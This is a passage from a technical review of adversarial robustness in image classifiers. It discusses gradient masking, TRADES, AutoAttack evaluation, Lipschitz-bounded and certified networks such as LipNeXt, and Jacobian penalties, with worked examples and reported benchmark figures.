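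This is gradient masking, which was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates that a major machine learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The defences hid gradients through steps without useful derivatives, through randomness, or through computations so deep that the gradients vanished or exploded. The attackers replaced those steps with smooth approximations, averaged the gradient over the randomness, or rewrote the problem to avoid the deep computation. Adversarial training withstood their attacks.

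In those seven defences, masking followed from the design. With logit pairing it arose during training, which is harder to spot in the code. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that can reveal either kind:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
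- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.
- Some images survive even when the budget is unlimited.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked their ImageNet network for some of these symptoms. The second symptom appears in Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST results. Their network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under default PGD but 54.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values at nearby random points. That difference would have revealed the problem but not its size, since the best attack reduced accuracy to 5.0%.

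### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived their penalty by splitting up a classifier's errors. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the classifier predicts the sign of a single score f(x). The natural error is the share of inputs x it gets wrong without an attack. The robust error is the share for which it gets some input within the budget wrong, possibly x itself.

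An input can count towards the robust error in two ways. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but the decision boundary lies within the budget. No input can do both, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that are correct but too close to the boundary. If a classifier gets 10% of images wrong and another 25% are correct but within reach of an attack, the robust error is 35%.

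Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

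Training cannot minimise these shares directly, because they change in jumps. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a decreasing function φ that is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge loss max(1 − a, 0). If the boundary lies within the budget of x, then some x′ in the budget has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, and φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 there for any positive λ. The average over inputs of the largest such value is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. An older result bounds the natural error in terms of the average of φ(f(x)y). Together these give Theorem 3.1:

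robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(average φ(f(x)y) − its minimum) + average of max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ).

Here R* is the lowest natural error that any classifier can achieve, the maximum runs over all x′ within the budget, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on φ. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity function. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for suitable losses, no tighter bound of this form holds for every data distribution.

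The theorem covers two classes. For more classes they used a heuristic extension, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write as

cross-entropy loss at x + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is Σ p_k(x) log(p_k(x)/p_k(x + δ)), which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If a change moves them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.23. If they move to 0.4 and 0.6, so that the answer changes, it is 0.55. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

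For each training image, the inner search maximises the divergence over δ. It cannot start at the image itself, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so it first adds a tiny amount of random noise. On CIFAR-10, it then takes ten PGD steps. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the clean image and the divergence at the point the search found.

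### Results and the effect of the weight

With β = 6, a wide residual network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (almost 8/255). An adversarially trained network had 87.30% and 47.04%. With β = 1, the TRADES network had 88.64% accuracy on clean images but only 49.14% under attack. Zhang and colleagues also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, where fooling their network took ℓ2 changes 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

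They also tested Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty, and the network trained with it had 0% accuracy under PGD. The penalty may have been too weak, since the network's accuracy on clean images (95.34%) was about the same as that of their undefended network (95.29%).

Unlike the ImageNet network with logit pairing, the TRADES network also withstood longer attacks. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, its accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%, and Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% with AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training lost about as much, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. Adversarial training can also reach this level without the penalty. One such network in Croce and Hein's list, whose training was stopped early to avoid robust overfitting, had 53.42%.

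Several differences between the methods may explain why TRADES held up better. Its inner search maximises the same quantity that training then reduces. Logit pairing attacks the label loss but penalises the distance between scores, and on ImageNet its attack also targeted chosen classes. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues emphasise as the basis for their penalty uses the true maximum over the budget, so it can't rule out masking when the search falls short of that maximum. Zhang and colleagues did not test the differences between the methods one at a time.

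### What the inner search misses

Ten gradient steps from one starting point can easily miss the worst input. In the earlier example with a dip, the TRADES search starts next to the image and ends at either x = 0.05, where the divergence is 0.001, or x = −0.2, where it is 0.015. The true maximum is 0.46, at x = 0.2, but training would treat this image as almost perfectly protected.

Zhang and colleagues checked their bound on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s and found that the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. But they used a 20-step attack to approximate the worst inputs. If the attack missed some of them, both sides would be too low. A certificate avoids this problem by bounding the maximum from above.

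Li and colleagues showed that the search can fail badly in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using TRADES with β = 3. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave very different results. (Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients.)

| TRADES on CIFAR-100 | Clean images | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
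|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked run had higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, so choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the wrong network. In some training epochs, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The gradient of the divergence term jumped when the failure began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues concluded that pulling the two outputs together was a main cause of the failure, as in logit pairing.

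At a batch size of 256, masking occurred in all ten runs with a penalty weight of β = 1, in seven with β = 3, and in none with β = 6. A smaller batch or a higher learning rate made masking more likely. On CIFAR-10 it was rare, occurring in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at the higher weights. The published CIFAR-10 result with β = 6 is therefore probably sound, as its AutoAttack score also suggests. Li and colleagues' warning against trusting plain TRADES as a baseline applies mainly to low weights and data sets with many classes.

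To correct the masking, they used the loss gradient after each epoch to estimate how much further the loss could rise from the point where the attack had stopped. When this value was high, meaning that the attack had not converged, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which usually ended the masking. This reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 of normal runs.

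### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune an attack for each new defence. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, and their version, Auto-PGD, changes both.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the attack's objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs it for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss, and again with a new loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, this is

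−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and −1, the DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by five doesn't change this loss but makes the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 41.16% under the DLR attack, because its high confidence made nearly all the cross-entropy gradients zero. In AutoAttack, the DLR attack targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

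The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, using linear approximations of the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the resulting scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the four attacks separately left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy, but together they left 18.50%. The defence's original paper had reported 52.4%.

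Croce and Hein's tests include several of the penalties on curvature and departure from linearity, all on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| CURE, wide residual network | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

None of these networks collapsed. Qin and colleagues had already tested local linearity regularisation with a very strong attack, and AutoAttack did no better.

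### The limits of a high AutoAttack score

A high AutoAttack score means four different attacks failed on most images at a stated budget in a stated norm. The true share of robust images may be lower, but sometimes only slightly. For an MNIST network trained so that its robustness could be proved, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy and a proof guaranteed 93.32%, so the true figure lies between them. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim it is the ultimate attack.

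AutoAttack's attacks are fixed, so a defence can defeat them without being robust. For example, some defences add extra "dummy" classes and count an answer in a dummy class as the real class it stands for. An ordinary attack can then push an image into the dummy class and stop making progress, although the defence still gives the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that these defences look state-of-the-art under AutoAttack, but that an attack designed to avoid the dummy classes is much more successful with 100 steps than AutoAttack is with 4,900.

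Masking can also occur in networks without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. Many were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and on one network a larger budget did not consistently make Auto-PGD more successful. A modified DLR loss fixed the zero gradients. The original loss needs a third-highest score, so it could not be used on these classifiers, which have only two classes.

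Testing randomised defences requires further care because a single run can be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes how faulty gradients and single trials inflated the apparent robustness of defences that clean up images with a generative model before classifying them. It calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

Even without severe masking, testing with PGD alone can overstate the benefit of a new training method. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a fast form of adversarial training reached 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the method beat N-FGSM by less than one percentage point.

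*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, says that later work has broadly shown regularisation and weight decay to be ineffective against attacks. This is fair for generic regularisers and clean logit pairing, but too sweeping for penalties on sensitivity around each image. CURE, local linearity regularisation and TRADES all kept most of their reported robustness under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on a high-end graphics card to test one large ImageNet network on 1,000 images. They compare their own score with AutoAttack and PGD rankings but treat neither as ground truth, because the results depend on the chosen norm, budget and attack settings. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that adversarial training has the same limit, since training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection against changes measured in other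 ways.

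## Networks with an enforced sensitivity limit

Penalties, attacks and random samples measure a network at a finite number of points. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the network's slope throughout a region. The easiest such bound to compute holds for every possible input and is calculated from the weights alone, one layer at a time. After training, anyone can use this bound to convert an image's margin into a certified radius.

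### From layer norms to a radius

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This is also the Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by the matrix. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013.

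Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two class scores:

f₁ = max(0, 3x₁) and f₂ = 3 max(0, x₂).

The first layer triples x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The second layer triples the second hidden unit and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so L is at most 9. At the input (1, 0.5) the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.5.

A change δ to the input moves the list of scores, treated as a vector, by at most L‖δ‖₂. The shortest movement that overturns the decision lowers the winning score by some amount a and raises a rival by the same amount. This closes the gap by 2a, but the vector moves only √(a² + a²) = √2·a. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 for each unit that the vector moves, and no change shorter than

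margin / (√2 L)

can alter the decision. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this formula. If the ℓ∞ norm measures both inputs and scores, the √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then move by the full amount.

With L = 9, the example has a certified radius of 0.12. The decision actually changes where x₁ = x₂, 0.35 away. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed the certificates in their experiments with a tighter formula that, like the global bound of Hein and Andriushchenko, treats each pair of classes separately. It multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. Here the product is 3 × √10, or about 9.5, and the radius rises to 0.16.

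### Why the product is too large

No direction in the example gets the full stretch from both layers, so the true value of L is 3, and the formula then gives exactly 0.35. The product would be right only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated that when each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers between them, the product is about π⁴, or 97, times too large.

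They also trained small ReLU networks with two inputs, where checking a fine grid of points gives the steepest slope almost exactly. Their method, SeqLip, tightens the product bound by treating neighbouring layers in pairs. For each pair, it searches for the on-off pattern of the units between them that amplifies the signal most.

| Linear layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
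|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 36 million. A margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 0.0000002. Residual connections cause a similar problem, since adding a block's input to its output adds 1 to the block's constant. Even if every block has a constant of 1, each one doubles the bound, and 32 blocks bring it to 4.3 billion.

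Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for every network. The slope of a ReLU network depends on which hidden units are on, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. If the network has one hidden layer and every output weight is 1, its gradient is the sum of the input weight vectors of the units that are on, and L is the length of the longest sum that any possible pattern gives. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding L can be as hard as maximising a quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem.

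Later results extend this hardness to other norms and to approximation. Jordan and Dimakis showed that even rough approximation is hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that exact computation is hard for every ℓp norm, even for networks with a single hidden layer. It also shows that, under a standard assumption, the computing time must grow like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs, so having few inputs helps only to a point. With a second hidden layer, approximating L within any factor is NP-hard.

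These are worst-case results, and trained networks can be easier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which relies on the slope of each activation staying between two known limits. It solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, and its bounds almost matched the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. However, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, used such a program during training and found that the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of activations, so doubling that number makes each solution take eight times as long. They also proved that the program can be split into one small problem per layer, but the solution for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so this split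 alone gives the same loose bound as multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

### Training against the bound

Since tightening the bound for a finished network is so hard, most researchers train networks for which the simple bound is already small. In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato penalised the spectral norm of each layer, which shrinks only the direction that the layer stretches most. *Parseval Networks* (2017) instead pulls every stretch factor towards 1. Its penalty on a weight matrix W is

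(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm adds up the squares of all entries and I is the identity matrix. A stretch factor s contributes (β/2)(s² − 1)². If the penalty reached zero, W would be orthogonal, so it would preserve the length of every vector.

Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is a known procedure for making a matrix orthogonal. A stretch factor of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and running the procedure to the end after every update would take too long. The weights therefore stay close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and the penalty does not strictly limit L.

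*Parseval Networks* reports state-of-the-art accuracy on clean images and notable improvements under attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues did not see this benefit when they trained 16-layer residual networks on the SVHN dataset of house-number photographs and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations of three sizes.

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 0.2 | Attack at 0.5 | Attack at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
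| Weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval penalty | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% | 0.94% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.27% | 73.66% | 20.35% | 1.39% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

They give two reasons. These networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network and can undo the shrinking caused by the penalty. Also, neither penalty increases the margins.

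Lipschitz-margin training deals with both. It includes batch normalisation in the bound on L. In its simplest form, it also adds √2cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the radius the user wants. If the correct class scores 5 and the wrong classes score 3 and −1, with L = 2 and c = 0.5, this adds 1.41 to each wrong score. The correct class's lead drops from 2 to 0.59, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.45. To reduce the loss, training has to increase the margin relative to L.

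Scaling up the scores no longer helps by itself, because doubling them also doubles L and the head start. With two classes, doubling the scores lowers the loss only at images where the correct class still leads after the head start, and those images already have a certified radius above c.

Lipschitz-margin training made the bound on L much tighter for a small convolutional network. With ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, compared with 1.4 times with Lipschitz-margin training. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the ordinary network, so the changes that fooled it were typically small enough that they provably could not fool the Lipschitz-margin network.

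The larger SVHN network did much worse, with a median certified radius of about 0.029. Changing some of its layers and training for a larger radius raised this to 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. The attack in the table is fairly weak, with 100 steps and no restarts, so the accuracies measured under it may be too high.

### Layers that cannot stretch

A stricter approach uses only layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1 before, during and after training. This does not restrict the decisions a network can make, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives the same answers with the same radii. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2.

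For one CIFAR-10 image in Brau and colleagues' example, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but its decision changed at a distance of only about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

Orthogonal matrices suit these networks because they stretch every direction by a factor of exactly 1. The layers therefore have no dominant directions that could be misaligned, and the product of their sensitivity limits stays close to the network's true sensitivity. ReLU fits less well because it sets negative values to zero, which discards differences between inputs. Many of these networks instead use activations that preserve lengths, such as sorting values within small groups or taking absolute values.

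One way to keep a matrix W orthogonal is to compute it from an unrestricted square matrix θ with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For two-by-two matrices, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, which is the angle of the rotation W. Training can set this angle to any value without breaking the limit, but the formula has to be computed for every layer in every training step. An alternative is to train W directly, remove from each update the part that would change lengths, and then move along the set of orthogonal matrices. In the two-by-two case, this changes the rotation angle slightly.

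Such a network still needs a training loss that favours large margins, or its certified radii will be correct but close to zero. Leino and colleagues' GloRo method adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest score among the original classes plus √2Lε. A prediction is certified for budget ε exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains directly for certificates.

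In theory, the limit need not prevent a good fit. Several designs with a constant of 1, including residual networks with ReLU, can provably approximate any function with that constant as closely as one likes. But according to Brau and colleagues, the proofs cover only functions with a single output, and the question is still open for functions that output a score for each class.

### Bounds around a single input

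A global limit also restricts the network far away from any image. Several other methods bound only what happens nearby.

In *Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein use the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear until some hidden unit switches on or off. For each image, they calculate a lower limit on the distance to the nearest switch, and the distance at which the decision would change if the network stayed linear. No change shorter than both distances can alter the decision. Their maximum-margin regulariser adds a penalty when either distance is below a target.

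For the earlier kinked classifier, the cross-Lipschitz penalty at x = 0 is zero. But the bend, where a unit switches on, is only 0.1 away, so with a target of 0.2 the maximum-margin regulariser adds a penalty of 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which training can reduce by moving the bend away. In a large network, some unit usually switches very close to the image, so the distances alone certify little. Croce and colleagues therefore ran separate verification programs after training. Verification is easier on the regularised networks because fewer units can switch within the perturbation budget.

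Interval bound propagation builds the robustness proof into the training loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed it for large networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The method gives each pixel an interval of all the values an attacker may choose, then works out an interval for every unit, layer by layer. It computes the cross-entropy from the lowest score in the correct class's interval and the highest score in each rival's.

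In the small network from the start of this section, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 around (1, 0.5) gives f₁ between 2.4 and 3.6 and f₂ between 0.9 and 2.1. Class 1 leads by at least 0.3, so no perturbation within the budget changes the decision. The interval loss is 0.55, compared with 0.20 for the unperturbed input. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, the interval loss never underestimates the worst case. A low value therefore guarantees robustness within the budget for that training image, and the same calculation certifies new images.

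The interval method ignores relationships between units. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but for x between −0.1 and 0.1 the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. In an ordinary deep network, such errors accumulate until the bounds are useless. Training therefore starts with a tiny input perturbation and increases it slowly, so that it can find weights that keep the intervals tight.

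A limit on curvature can also give certificates, if it is proved rather than estimated from samples. Suppose the lead at an image is 1, its gradient there has length 0.5, and its global Lipschitz constant is 2. The Lipschitz certificate is 0.5. If the curvature is at most 1, Weng and colleagues' curvature formula gives a certificate of 1.0. The curvature certificate is larger than the Lipschitz one as long as the curvature limit is below 6.

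Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compute such a limit layer by layer. If g feeds into f, the curvature of the combination is at most

(curvature of g) × (Lipschitz constant of f) + (curvature of f) × (Lipschitz constant of g)².

When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this reduces to a sum over the layers, which grows much more slowly with depth than a product. The method requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLU. With a penalty on the limit, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network had 62.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, compared with 60.6% and 42.7% for a similar network trained with a Lipschitz-based method. Another network had 47.16% certified accuracy and 48.46% accuracy under PGD, so its true robust accuracy is between the two, a range of 1.3 points.

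Randomised smoothing, which certifies the vote over noisy copies of an image, works even if the underlying network is very steep, because the noise makes the vote shares change gradually. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top two classes have vote shares p_A and p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The network can have any design, but the true vote shares have to be estimated, which takes thousands of passes per image and leaves a small chance, usually kept below 0.1%, that a certificate is false.

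### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks with a built-in sensitivity limit did poorly on large data sets and gained little from extra size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*. Their method updates orthogonal matrices directly, using a short approximation to the matrix exponential, and corrects the accumulated rounding error once per pass through the data.

LipNeXt also removes convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges and preserves all lengths can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

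The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets. AOL and BRONet are earlier designs with a built-in limit.

| Network | Weights | Clean images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
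| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt is slightly better than BRONet. Making LipNeXt four times larger improves accuracy on clean images and at the smallest perturbation budget but lowers it at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding training images from a generative model fixed this.

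For ImageNet, separate LipNeXt networks were trained for two perturbation budgets. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt had 57.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, trained with generated images, had 52.3% and 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the weights, so LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy is small for its size. At a budget of 1, LipNeXt had 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an older and much smaller network. On a 400-class subset, quadrupling the width of the layers raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

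### Transformers

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, the operation that transformers use to combine tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image). Attention multiplies tokens by one another to compute a weight for each, then applies those weights to the tokens. When the tokens have larger numerical values, a small change can shift the weights more, so attention's slope has no upper limit over all possible inputs.

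In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer's design so that its sensitivity had a limit. They rescaled attention, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, removed the normalisation layers and limited the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. This worked well on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, where a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token.

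On internet text, a transformer with 145 million weights and a sensitivity bound of 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for a well-tuned ordinary transformer. Allowing larger weights raised accuracy to 36.5% but also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the ordinary transformer required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for any margin to give a useful radius.

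The true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose because the largest internal value on a big batch of text was 160 in this transformer, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The looseness grows with depth, as it does for the product of layer norms. Their bound also measures a change by the size of the most affected token's vector, so even the bound of 10 does not translate directly into a radius in pixels.

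Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for changes to one token while the others stay fixed. They proved that transformers built from such layers can approximate any function that obeys the same kind of limit. For changes to the other tokens, they proved only that some finite constant exists, but an attacker can alter all of an image's patches at once. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

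### What a certificate costs and what it leaves out

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the radius. LipNeXt's 92.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images is close to the 93.6% of the network with the highest AutoAttack score on that dataset, but an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is small. It lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 steps on the 0–255 scale, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes up to 12 times as large in ℓ2 norm, so certified accuracy at 36/255 is not comparable with the usual AutoAttack figures. On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points.

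More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the training set raised it by about 5%.

A network with a known Lipschitz constant comes with a guarantee that no change to an input within a certain radius will alter its answer. The radius can be computed for any new input in the same pass that produces the answer, and no future attack can overturn the guarantee. Such networks are useful where a small proven radius is worth more than a larger one that has only held up in tests, but less useful where the likely changes are much larger than the proven radius.

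A certificate covers only changes that are small in the norm it uses. If a white stroke in a digit is 20 pixels tall, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixel values by the full range, an ℓ2 change of 6.3. That is about six times the median radius from Lipschitz-margin training, though a person would hardly notice it. Rotations, fog and new camera angles are outside the guarantee for the same reason. For text, researchers have begun to certify against up to a fixed number of edits instead, but each new measure of distance needs its own bound.

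A certified answer can also be wrong. The best LipNeXt network misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and some of those wrong answers may have large certified radii. In use, there are no labels to check answers against, and a wrong answer with a large margin gets the same kind of certificate as a correct one.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic and a correct value of L. The power method, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray, whose work Brau and colleagues describe, found exploitable errors in the published program for GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Algorithms that approach the spectral norm from above avoid underestimating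 L. Rounding errors are harder to rule out for networks like LipNeXt, which save computation by training with low-precision numbers.

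## How the penalties compare

Penalties reduce a network's slopes only at or near the training images, whereas a built-in sensitivity limit bounds them everywhere. The penalties differ in which slopes they include and how much weight they give each one.

### The Jacobian penalty

The Jacobian of a network at an input is the table of all derivatives of its class scores, with one row per class and one column per input value. Row k is the gradient ∇f_k. The Jacobian penalty is the sum of all the squared entries,

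‖J‖² = Σ_k ‖∇f_k‖₂²,

which training averages over the images. Jakubovitz and Giryes compared a penalty of this kind with the cross-Lipschitz penalty in 2018.

Part of this sum has no bearing on the decision. Let ḡ be the average of the K gradients, which is the slope that all the scores share. Expanding the squares in the cross-Lipschitz penalty Ω at a single image gives

‖J‖² = (K/2) Ω + K‖ḡ‖².

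In the earlier three-class linear example, ‖J‖² is 7, made up of 20/3 from the differences between scores and 1/3 from the shared slope.

Computing every row takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, needed only one pass. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, add up the scores using the entries of v as weights, and compute the gradient of that sum. On average over v,

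‖J‖² = K × average of ‖∇(v·f)‖₂².

If v picks out only the first score in the example, the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12. The second score alone gives 3 and the third gives 6, and the average of the three is the correct value of 7. A single estimate can be far off. With ten classes, its standard deviation can reach 1.2 times the true value. Training averages over a batch, however, and for 100 images with similar Jacobians the error falls to about 12%. On MNIST, one random vector per image led to practically the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the algorithm in the paper, because the printed formula for averaging several vectors lacks the factor K.)

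The same shortcut works for the cross-Lipschitz penalty if we subtract the average entry from v, rescale v to length 1, and multiply the squared gradient by 2(K − 1)/K instead of K. The shared slope then cancels, and the average of the result over v is Ω. The penalty therefore doesn't inherently require the tenfold training time that Hein and Andriushchenko reported.

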